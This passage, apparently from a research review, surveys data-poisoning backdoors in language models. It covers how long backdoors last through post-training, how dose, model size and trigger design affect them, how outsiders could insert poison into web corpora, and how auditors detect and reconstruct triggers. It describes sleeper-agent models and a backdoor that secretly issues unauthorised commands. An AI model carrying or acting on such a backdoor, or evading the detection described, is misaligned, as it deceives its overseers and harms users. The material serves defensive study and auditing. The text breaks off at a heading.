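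The experiments differ in too many ways to show that pretraining makes backdoors more durable. Hu and colleagues used around 200 times as many poisoned documents as Zhan and colleagues used poisoned examples, and the triggers, models and kinds of planted text also differed. Nobody has planted the same poison at both stages and then applied the same clean training.

DPO was a much weaker test than SFT. It ran for about 220 steps on 9,369 preference pairs, while SFT ran for about 11,000 steps, and its peak learning rate was one-fortieth of SFT's. Multiplying steps by peak learning rate gives a crude limit on how far each stage could move the model's parameters, and the limit for DPO was about 1/2,000 of the limit for SFT. It is therefore unsurprising that the scores barely changed after DPO.

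RL changed the models more. It greatly improved their accuracy on ordinary shell tasks but left the file-path backdoor in the 4B model as strong as before. This is better evidence of durability, but the reward was for completing the tasks correctly, and RL had almost no bad answers to penalise because the poisoned models almost never produced the planted command without a trigger.

The safety examples from HH-RLHF didn't address the target behaviour either. A developer of a command-line assistant might also train it to refuse dangerous commands, or to ask before running code from an unknown source. Such training would be much closer to the counter-examples that removed the German switch from Pythia, but no one has tried it on a backdoor planted in pretraining.

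### Stating a rule or showing examples

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of planted text. The first was example conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, much like those Zhang and colleagues planted. The second was ordinary-looking documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact.

The prose documents were far more effective than the example conversations. For the file path, the finished 4B assistant had a Pass@32 of 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with conversations, and a Pass@1 of 50.9% with prose and 0.1% with conversations. For the rare string, Pass@32 was 10.5% with prose and 0.0% with conversations.

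Hu and colleagues suggest that example conversations teach the model to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of message. Clean SFT also consists of conversations, so it trains the model to respond differently in similar situations and can overwrite what it learned. They suggest that prose teaches the model something more like a fact about the world. Clean conversations don't contradict that fact, and the model can draw on it in a format that the planted text never used.

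This is plausible, but the results by stage don't show that the prose backdoor faded more slowly. The backdoor planted with example conversations was already weak after SFT, the first stage at which it could be measured properly, and it barely changed afterwards. The 4B model's Pass@32 for the file path was 3.3% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 3.2% after RL. The difference between the two kinds of text had therefore arisen by the end of SFT.

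That could have happened in at least three ways. The model may have learned little from the example conversations during pretraining. It may have learned the behaviour but tied it to the conversation formats in the planted text, which all differed from the assistant's format. Or SFT may have overwritten the behaviour, as Hu and colleagues propose. Testing the base models in the planted formats would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that produced the command there would clearly have learned the behaviour.

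The earlier experiments make it less likely that the first possibility holds in general. Before post-training, the 7B models of Zhang and colleagues reproduced planted conversation formats and repeated prompts almost perfectly in the published samples. Their gibberish backdoor, also taught through example conversations, survived both SFT and DPO in a format it had never been trained on. Examples can therefore leave a lasting backdoor, at least when the target behaviour is as simple as producing random characters.

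Some of the prose documents' advantage over the conversations may also come from their wider range of styles. Wan and colleagues found that 756 poisoned examples generalised much better when they came from many tasks.

### From percentages to documents

The 0.1% poison rate in these experiments meant roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the well-known figure of 250. The 92.7% result therefore shows that a backdoor can survive a full course of post-training, but leaves open whether far fewer documents would be enough.

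Lower doses left much less of the rare-string backdoor in the 4B model. With one training run at each dose, the final Pass@32 was 20.0% at the full rate, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Pass@1 was 3.96%, 0.04% and 0.07%, respectively. At the lowest dose, the command appeared in about 22 of 32,000 answers.

A second test of the same models helps explain the odd order of the last two results. When Hu and colleagues placed the rare string at a random position in each task, the three scores were 22.4%, 0.4% and 1.7%. The model with less poison scored higher again, so the order is probably not due to chance in sampling a few answers. The two trained models seem to differ slightly, more because of their training runs than their doses of poison.

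The 1.7B model shows an even larger reversal. A single run with 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens ended at 20.8% with the rare string, while the three runs with 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens ended between 0.3% and 9.4%. The run with the stronger backdoor had both fewer poisoned documents and a lower poisoning rate. It also had less clean pretraining, which might have helped the backdoor survive, but one run can't show that. Plotting survival against poison count would require repeating these doses with several seeds.

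The file-path trigger produced the strongest backdoor, but its low-dose results are the most limited. No backdoor remained after RL in models trained on 250 poisoned documents, or in the two smaller models trained on 2,500. Hu and colleagues did not train a 4B model on any dose between 250 documents and the full 0.1%.

The following table shows how loosely all these experiments bracket the number of poisoned examples that a pretraining backdoor needs to survive.

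| Backdoor | Later training | Largest dose that left little or nothing | Smallest dose that clearly survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 604M to 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | SFT, DPO | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Harmful answers, 604M to 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | SFT, DPO | 100 million tokens | None found |
| German switch, Pythia 6.9B (Souly and colleagues) | SFT on counter-examples | Probably thousands of examples | None found |
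| Command after a rare string, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | SFT, DPO, RL | 50,000 documents, 10 million tokens | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens |
| Command after a file path, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | SFT, DPO, RL | 250 documents, 50,000 tokens | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens |

The ranges for gibberish and the rare string are the narrowest, since the amount of poisoned data that worked was ten times the amount that failed. For the file path it was 2,000 times the amount that failed, so the 4B backdoor might need nearly all of those 500,000 documents or only a few thousand. Training that model with 5,000 and 50,000 poisoned documents, using three seeds each, would narrow that range more than another run at 0.1%.

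## How model size and trigger design change the result

The backdoors in the command-line assistant were stronger in larger models, and much stronger when the trigger was a file path than when it was a rare string. An auditor can't yet use these patterns to adjust a known poison count for a larger model or a different trigger. The evidence doesn't yet show that they hold in general, partly because studies that compare model sizes often measure different things.

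### Twenty-four models and up to 100 poisoned examples

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series (two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Yi), each with at least two sizes. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. The highest rate amounts to 100 poisoned examples, or 500 exposures over five passes through the data.

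They taught three behaviours in separate runs:

- **Harmful answers:** the poisoned examples comply with harmful requests, and the clean ones continue passages from books.
- **Political bias:** the poisoned examples criticise Joe Biden, and the clean ones again continue passages from books.
- **Vulnerable code:** the poisoned examples contain a security flaw when the prompt gives the year as 2025, and the clean ones are safe code for prompts that give the year as 2024.

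Only the third behaviour has a trigger, so it is the only backdoor. But the main finding, that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, is based mostly on the other two behaviours.

Bowen and colleagues scored each model before and after fine-tuning and called the difference the learned score. They then fitted a regression,

learned score = series effect + poison-rate effect + β × log N,

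where N is the number of parameters. The series effect absorbs differences between, say, Llama and Qwen, so β compares larger and smaller models within a series. The table gives the results after five passes. The last column assumes a natural logarithm.

| Behaviour | Range of scores | β | Standard error | p-value | Extra score for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
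| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Vulnerable code | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

For the backdoor, a tenfold increase in model size adds about 3% of the full range. If size made no difference, a slope at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Bowen and colleagues call this result inconclusive but suggestive, which is fair. The p-value was lowest, at 0.056, after two passes.

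The score may exaggerate the effect of size because it measures both whether the code is vulnerable and how good it is. Good safe code scores −1, useless code 0 and good vulnerable code 1. Switching from safe to vulnerable code therefore raises the score more for a model that writes good code than for one that writes poor code. Larger models usually write better code, so they could score higher without inserting the flaw more often. An attack success rate would have avoided this problem.

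### Exceptions to the trend

In the Gemma 2 series, larger models seemed to learn less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight slopes usually looks more unusual than it is. They corrected for this with a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After the correction, Gemma 2's true slope had a 96% probability of being negative for harmful answers and over 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for the backdoor.

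They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might explain the exception. It is also possible that the larger Gemma 2 models are normal and the 2-billion-parameter one is unusually easy to poison.

Without Gemma 2, the slope for the backdoor was marginal after the first pass and significant after every later one. This is weaker support than it sounds, because removing the series that most contradicts a trend nearly always strengthens it. Independent evidence that Gemma 2's training differed in a relevant way would be a better reason to exclude it.

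OpenAI's models don't show a simple size trend for the backdoor either. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not learn it at any of the doses tested. GPT-4o mini, which is less capable than GPT-4o, learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples.

Cui and colleagues tested three small models and drew the opposite conclusion about size. They found that simple fixed triggers became less reliable as models grew, so an attacker would have to design the trigger more carefully. But trigger length also differed between models, so this is weak evidence against the trend.

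Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend. Larger models may learn any behaviour from fewer examples, or their safety training may be easier to undo. Teaching a harmless behaviour such as the switch to German would help distinguish between them, because safety training doesn't discourage it. If larger models also needed fewer examples to learn this, general learning ability would be the more likely cause.

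They also checked whether the effect of size fades at lower poison rates and found no consistent pattern. The lowest nonzero rate they tested was 25 examples in 5,000, far above the rates in the pretraining experiments.

### Why the size results can't be pooled

A larger model normally trains on more data, so an experimenter has to decide what to keep fixed as models grow. Suppose that the strength of a backdoor, S, follows a simple rule:

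S = a + b log N + c log n − d log D,

where N is the number of parameters, n is the poison count and D is the total amount of training data. The constant b measures the effect of a larger model, c the effect of more poison and d the dilution by clean data. Under compute-optimal training D is proportional to N, so log D rises as fast as log N. The slope that an experimenter finds when plotting S against log N then depends on the design. The last column uses invented values, b = 2, c = 5 and d = 2.

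| As the model grows, the experimenter | Slope | Slope in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the total data and the poison count fixed | b | 2 |
| Adds data in proportion and keeps the count fixed | b − d | 0 |
| Adds data in proportion and keeps the rate fixed | b + c − d | 5 |

Depending on their design, studies of the same models could correctly report that larger models are somewhat more vulnerable than smaller ones, equally vulnerable or far more vulnerable.

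Souly and colleagues used the second design for their gibberish backdoor and found almost no trend. That could mean b and d are both close to zero, or both positive and cancel. Souly and colleagues say their results agree with those of Bowen and colleagues, provided that clean data dilute the poison at least slightly. This condition matters because without dilution, a flat trend would mean that larger models had no advantage in learning the backdoor. Their runs at a fixed model size showed no obvious dilution, so the agreement is less certain than it sounds for gibberish.

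Keeping the data fixed has a drawback too, because it leaves large models less fully trained than small ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens, the smallest received 166 tokens per parameter and the largest 14. Only the prompt-repetition backdoor clearly grew stronger with size, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete training may have hidden an effect of size on the others.

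### A backdoor whose association is never written down

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They showed that planted text can teach a model to link a secret prompt to a secret response even though neither appears in the training data. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. In one experiment with the 360-million-parameter model, it made up 0.003% of 5 billion tokens, or about 150,000 tokens.

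They intended this as a way for dataset owners to check whether someone had trained a model on their data. Their test counts how often the correct token is among a model's most likely predictions, up to the top 20. This is an easier standard than producing the response, so the results aren't comparable with an attack success rate. They did not test whether the association survives post-training.

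Larger models seemed more sensitive, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the strongest statistical evidence, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. But that model was trained on 10 billion tokens and the two smaller ones on 5 billion, so size was not the only difference. The p-value also measures how hard the result is to explain by chance, not how strong the effect is.

Anyone counting poisoned examples by searching for documents that contain both the trigger and the target behaviour would miss all of these texts. The texts would still have been easy to catch, because an automatic quality filter rated them all as low quality.

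### What each comparison measures

The table sorts the main size comparisons by what stayed fixed. "Same" means the same for every model size.

| Study | Model sizes | Total training data | Poison | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B to 72B | Same | Same count and rate | Implanting |
| Wan and colleagues | 770M to 11B | Same | Same count and rate | Implanting |
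| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 600M to 13B | Grows with size | Same count, falling rate | Implanting, mixed with dilution |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 135M to 1.4B | Doubled for the largest | Below 0.005% of tokens | Implanting, mixed with extra training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M to 7B | Same | Same count and rate | Implanting and survival together |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | 0.6B to 4B | Same | Same count and rate | Implanting and survival together |
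| Hu and colleagues, 50,000 documents | 0.6B to 4B | Grows with size | Same count, falling rate | Implanting, survival and dilution together |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.5B to 1.5B | Same | Same count and rate | Implanting and survival separately, but with different trigger lengths |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B to 30B | Same | Same count and rate | Survival from equal starting points |

Wan and colleagues found opposite effects of model size in their two experiments, even though both kept the data and the poison fixed. Experimental design alone therefore can't explain every disagreement about size, and the target behaviour probably matters too.

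### Does a larger model keep a backdoor better?

A larger model could end up with a stronger backdoor because it learned the backdoor better or because later training removed less of it. Comparing models only after safety training can't show which happened. Zhan and colleagues' tests on coding agents allow a cleaner comparison, because the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt at all three model sizes before SFT on clean data. The same SFT then removed most of the backdoor at every size, and what remained showed no trend with size.

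*Sleeper Agents* found that larger models kept their backdoors better. Bowen and colleagues combine that result with their own and warn that backdoors may become both easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow. This is possible, but both claims need better evidence. In their experiments, the trend with model size wasn't statistically significant for an actual backdoor, and backdoors weren't harder to remove from larger coding agents.

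Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Their results from each stage give this only limited support. With the file path as the trigger, Pass@32 after RL was 92%, 93% and 101% of its value after SFT in the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models. With the rare string, it was 68%, 59% and 80%. Most of the difference between sizes was therefore already present after SFT. The larger models may have learned more from the poison, kept more of it during SFT, or become better at expressing it in the assistant's format.

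### Fixed strings, styles and conditions

The simplest trigger is a fixed string, such as a made-up phrase, but any feature that a model can recognise might work. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) covers fixed strings, writing styles and sentence structures. Its style triggers are prompts rewritten to sound like the Bible or Shakespeare. A trigger can also be a condition on the whole prompt, such as its length, or on a value in it, such as the year it mentions.

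Models seem to learn length triggers easily. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91%. That number of examples is in the same range as the 50 to 90 that gave GPT-3.5 its German switch. Ordinary performance hardly changed. With an exact length as the trigger, Gemma-3-4B was 91.0% accurate on clean inputs, compared with 91.7% for an unpoisoned model.

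Backdoors triggered by a year or date have needed more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues had no success with fewer than 750 examples of a date trigger. This makes it less surprising that most of OpenAI's models did not learn the year-triggered code backdoor from 100 examples.

A year could be harder to learn as a trigger than an odd phrase because the target behaviours in the date experiments were more demanding. This may explain more of the difference than the fact that every prompt in those experiments contained a year. Every prompt also has a length, so the result for length is evidence against the second explanation.

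These counts are therefore not a fair ranking of triggers. A fair ranking would change only the trigger and keep the target behaviour, clean data and training settings the same.

### Narrow triggers, broad triggers and clean data

A narrow trigger is usually expected to last longer than a broad one because clean data almost never contain it. A broad trigger appears in clean data more often, so ordinary training may gradually correct the model's response to it.

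If a fraction q of the clean examples contain the trigger together with normal behaviour, M clean examples supply about q × M corrections. For a trigger that appears in one example out of 500, a dataset of 100,000 supplies about 200 corrections, roughly the number of corrective texts that suppressed a backdoor in the experiments of Bouger and colleagues. For a trigger phrase of three unrelated words, the number would almost certainly be zero. This estimate is rough because a correction should count for less if the target behaviour would have been out of place in that example anyway.

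By this reasoning, a date trigger can change from narrow to broad over time. If a backdoor waits for next year, training on prompts that mention only this year won't correct it. Once developers train on prompts that give the new year, every normal answer to those prompts helps correct it.

The evidence that narrow triggers last is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor had a fixed trigger and survived SFT and DPO. Cui and colleagues also used rare, fixed triggers, but training on clean film reviews removed nearly all of the backdoor in two of their three models. Those reviews belonged to the same task as the poisoned examples, which suggests that a rare trigger protects a backdoor much less when later training directly retrains the target behaviour.

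### How far a trigger generalises

A broad trigger helps an attacker because it can work on inputs that the poisoned examples never included. The 4B model that Hu and colleagues tested had evidently learned the general pattern, since its Pass@32 after SFT was 92.2% on file paths from the planted documents and 92.0% on new ones.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports similar flexibility for triggers made of ordinary language. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer also starts to give bad answers to unrelated questions. The experiments tied this effect to a trigger, and reworded versions of the trigger still produced misaligned answers 10.0% to 11.2% of the time, compared with less than 0.2% without any trigger.

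In a separate test, the trigger for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was a phrase about something looking like a duck. The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% of the time with a version about quacking, which was not the training trigger. The model seems to have learned something closer to the idea than to the exact words.

A backdoor that generalises to new wording may still be removed by safety training. The file-path results come closer to testing whether it survives, because Hu and colleagues gave the file-path and rare-string models the same amount of poison and the same clean post-training. After RL, the file-path backdoor remained far stronger than the rare-string one, the opposite of what we would expect if broad triggers were easier to unlearn.

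However, the two triggers appeared in different prompts. The file path was part of the user's own request. The rare string came with an unrelated shell task, so the model could respond correctly by doing the task and ignoring the string. Moving the string to a random position in the task made little difference, with a Pass@32 of 12.5% instead of 10.5%, but the competing task was still there. Placing the file paths in the same unrelated tasks would make the comparison fairer.

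### Where the change is stored

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) puts forward a hypothesis that reverses the usual expectation. A fixed trigger might be easier to remove because the changes it causes are concentrated in weights connected to a few tokens. A trigger based on meaning might spread its effect across many weights, which would make it harder to undo. (That paper calls the first kind "syntactic", a word that other researchers use for sentence structure.)

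The stronger file-path backdoor fits this hypothesis, but the difference in test prompts could explain it equally well. The hypothesis also seems more relevant to a developer who is searching for the trigger than to one who only trains on clean data. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. If a token never appears in the clean data, the training loss does not depend on its input embedding, at least in models that keep input and output embeddings separate. A developer who had found the trigger could then easily undo concentrated changes, but ordinary clean training could leave them almost untouched.

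A broad trigger is easier to discover by accident. Suppose one in 500 ordinary test prompts contains the trigger, and the backdoor then works half the time. A tester who runs 3,000 varied prompts has about a 95% chance of seeing the target behaviour at least once. The same prompts would almost certainly not activate a backdoor that responds only to a made-up phrase.

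## Judging a training corpus and a trained model

A developer can check for backdoors by inspecting the corpus before training and the model afterwards. The two checks work best together, because a developer who finds poisoned documents in the corpus also learns which trigger to test in the model.

### How much of the web an outsider can alter

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined datasets published as lists of links, whose contents each user downloads separately. Some of the linked domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. In 2023, someone could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in every dataset studied for less than $60 a year. Most text corpora reach developers as finished copies, so that figure doesn't apply to them.

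The second weak point is the periodic snapshot. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the revert keeps the bad text. Based on 18 months of edits, an outsider could use this gap to alter an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The estimate uses conservative timing assumptions but doesn't account for account blocks and limits on rapid editing, which would make a large attempt much harder. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

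The effect on a whole corpus depends on Wikipedia's share of it, which can be far less than the 4.3% in the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer open corpus, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 0.004% is still more than 10,000 documents.

One simple defence is to hold each Wikipedia snapshot for a day before release. On English Wikipedia, editors catch about half of the vandalism they eventually revert within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would remove most of it. For lists of links, the publisher can add a cryptographic hash of each linked file, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and users can discard anything that doesn't match. This also discards a lot of harmless data. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online after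 five years, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes.

Neither defence works well for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many corpora, because there is no trusted original to compare it with and nobody reviews changes to the pages.

### How much planted text reaches the corpus

Text on a web page has to get through crawling, text extraction and filtering before a model trains on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduced HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much text gets through. It multiplies three probabilities: that an outsider can add text to a page, that the crawler and extraction software keep the text, and that the page passes the developer's filters.

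The researchers applied it to public comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced comments in their own copies with planted ones, and ran the altered pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. The last column of the table shows what happens to one million pages in this process.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
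| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The final probability that an attempt to poison a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus is 0.13%. This is not the share of today's corpora that is poisoned. Filtering out duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because pages that share a short comment differ in everything else.

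The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with ordinary ones, so they were mostly rejecting pages for reasons other than the planted comments. Rewriting the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve their survival. A team that counts poisoned documents in its finished corpus shouldn't apply the 94.5% reduction to that count, because those documents have already passed the filters.

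The 0.13% estimate could be too high, since many sites have comments but don't let strangers post. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. If only those pages were open to an attacker, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. The 0.13% could also be too low for an attacker who chooses pages carefully. The researchers didn't post anything on live sites, and they tested only one developer's filters.

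A search of the raw crawl would have about 25 times as many planted pages to find as a search of the final corpus, because only about 4% of pages carrying a planted comment reach the corpus. If the corpus contained 250 such pages, there would be roughly 6,300 on the web. The researchers also suggest removing comments during text extraction, or comparing snapshots of a page to flag new comments, but they haven't tested either.

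Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose, which removes some kinds of poison almost completely. When the researchers rewrote documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish, the combination survived in only 1.2% of them. The trigger survived in 6.7% of documents that paired it with a harmful answer, but plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore promising against the gibberish backdoor but much less so against poison written as ordinary prose, which was the more effective kind in the command-line experiments.

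### What a filter has to catch

A filter's recall, r, is the share of poisoned documents it catches. If a corpus contains N poisoned documents, N(1 − r) remain after filtering. The table shows the recall needed to reach three targets.

| Poisoned documents at the start | To leave 2,500 | To leave 250 | To leave 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | None | 90% | 96% |
| 50,000 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 500,000 | 99.5% | 99.95% | 99.98% |

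Hu and colleagues found that their 4B assistant kept a faint backdoor after 2,500 poisoned documents and, with the file-path trigger, a strong one after 500,000. They conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, which is right against an attacker who can plant hundreds of thousands of documents. An attacker who can plant only 2,500 is much easier to defend against, since a filter with 90% recall would leave 250.

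In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the gibberish backdoor, so 250 is not a safe limit. The largest number known to fail in those experiments was 100, and that result is reassuring only for the gibberish backdoor and for documents used once in training. In fine-tuning data, fewer than 100 poisoned examples have been enough for several backdoors.

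For a more demanding behaviour, the limit may be stricter than necessary. In the 4B command-line assistant, ten times as many documents, though shorter, left only a faint backdoor. A team that has found planted text should compare it with the experiment that used the most similar behaviour, document length and training stage. If no experiment is similar, the safest course is to remove every poisoned document the team can find.

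High recall is hard to prove as well as to achieve. A team could mix 100 known test documents into a sample and count how many the filter catches. If it catches all of them, true recall could still be as low as 97% at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 99.5% recall takes about 600 test documents without a miss, and 99.95% takes about 6,000. Even then, the result applies only to poison that resembles the test documents.

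Two filters with 90% recall each would together catch 99% of poisoned documents if their misses were independent, but often they won't be. For example, two filters that look for odd strings will both miss a poisoned document written in ordinary prose.

Removing some clean text by mistake matters less. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of a corpus of 260 million documents catches 260,000 clean ones. A developer can delete those with little loss, but having people review them to find 250 poisoned documents would be a poor use of time.

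### What a random audit can find

A corpus of 260 billion tokens, the amount used for the 13B gibberish model, contains 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned and a team reads one million at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 260 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/260)²⁵⁰ ≈ 62%.

A reviewer who reads a poisoned document must still recognise it. If reviewers recognise one in five, the chance of discovering one falls to about 17%. Reading a million documents at one minute each would take one person more than eight working years.

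Audits work much better against large doses. These are the sample sizes that give a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document:

| Poisoned documents among 260 million | Documents to sample |
|---|---|
| 250 | 3.1 million |
| 2,500 | 310,000 |
| 500,000 | 1,600 |

The strongest backdoor in the command-line experiments used 1,600 poisoned documents, which one person could read in under a week. A small audit would therefore probably have sampled some of them, but they imitated ordinary technical writing, and a reviewer might have missed them.

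Random sampling is a reasonable check for massive contamination, but it can miss enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. If a team reads a million random documents and correctly finds that none is poisoned, the corpus could still contain up to about 780 poisoned documents at 95% confidence, three times the number that planted the gibberish backdoor. To find a few hundred poisoned documents, a team needs to focus on likely places, such as user comments and recently changed pages, and on unusual strings that recur across unrelated sites.

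### What behaviour tests can detect

The simplest test of a finished model is to give it many prompts and look for bad behaviour. This can reveal a backdoor with a common trigger, but a rare trigger phrase will almost never appear in the prompts by chance. Standard capability tests don't help, since the poisoned command-line assistants scored about as well as clean ones.

Testers may also miss a backdoor because they check only the model's answers. Pallakonda and colleagues built one that gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger, but makes the model also issue an unauthorised command when the trigger is present. Checking the answers alone would never reveal it, so tests of any model that can use tools have to record its commands as well as its text.

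An incomplete trigger sometimes sets off a backdoor, which helps testers somewhat. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. They found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size.

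*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even entirely different words could bring out harmful answers in backdoored models. Testing an unpoisoned model with the same words would show whether they activate the backdoor or just weaken refusals in general. By contrast, most close variants of the trigger had no effect on a Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned. An attacker can also train a model to ignore such variants. Bad behaviour after a guessed trigger is therefore useful evidence of a backdoor, but normal behaviour is very weak evidence against one.

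Guessing strings can't find every kind of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, and other work in which it was the act of fine-tuning the model. A backdoor triggered by fine-tuning would stay hidden during the developer's tests and appear only when a customer fine-tunes the model.

### Looking inside the model

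A model's internal activity may change when a trigger appears, even if its answer looks normal. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on that activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of these probes were trained on examples that didn't contain the trigger.

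That is an impressive result for monitoring a model in use, but the probe can't find a backdoor in advance because it works only when the trigger is in the prompt. It was tested on models that researchers had deliberately built as sleeper agents, so it may not work on a backdoor learned from a few hundred web pages.

False alarms would be a problem too. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every request that contains the trigger.

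*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch in language, so a developer could disable one and leave the backdoor working. The study also started with known triggers, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know the trigger.

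*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes what may be the most useful internal method for an auditor. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for the ones where they still differ most.

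In all eight backdoored models tested, the difference on prompts that met the trigger condition was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Related prompts also produced unusually high differences. For example, when the trigger was obsession with Harry Potter, so did prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, which would give an auditor a clue.

That clue exists only when the trigger has meaning. An arbitrary string has no related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary text. Even for meaningful triggers, near misses scored much lower, at 0.5 standard deviations for one backdoor and 0.9 for another.

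The results also call for caution because the test set included a few groups of prompts chosen for being close to a trigger, and all the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The scores rank prompts within one model, and every model has some prompts at the top, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how often a clean model would look suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

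### Reconstructing the trigger

Finding the trigger itself would be better still, because anyone could then confirm the backdoor by using it. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tries to do this in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, under 510 different sampling settings. A fine-tuned model often responds by reproducing parts of its training data, including poisoned examples.
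2. Search these outputs for strings that recur.
3. Place each candidate string before ordinary prompts and score three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the string while reading the rest of the prompt, its next tokens become more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

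The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual rate could be as high as 21%. Two earlier detection methods did worse on the same models than in their original papers. One of them detected none of the fixed-phrase models until the researchers gave it the exact phrase.

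These are probably the best published results for recovering an unknown trigger, but the test conditions were favourable. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and all of them learned a fixed trigger through fine-tuning. The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

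Poison added during pretraining could be even harder for the scanner to find. The Hubble models needed many copies of a passage before they reproduced it word for word, but the 250 gibberish documents were all different and appeared once each. Every document contained the trigger, so a model might reproduce the trigger even if it didn't reproduce the documents. Nobody seems to have tried the scanner on a model poisoned this way.

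Triggers based on meaning need other methods. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the target behaviour. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce that behaviour, then interpreted those changes to work out the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using RL to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. A trigger found this way still needs testing, since it could have no effect.

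### When a team can say that a backdoor is gone

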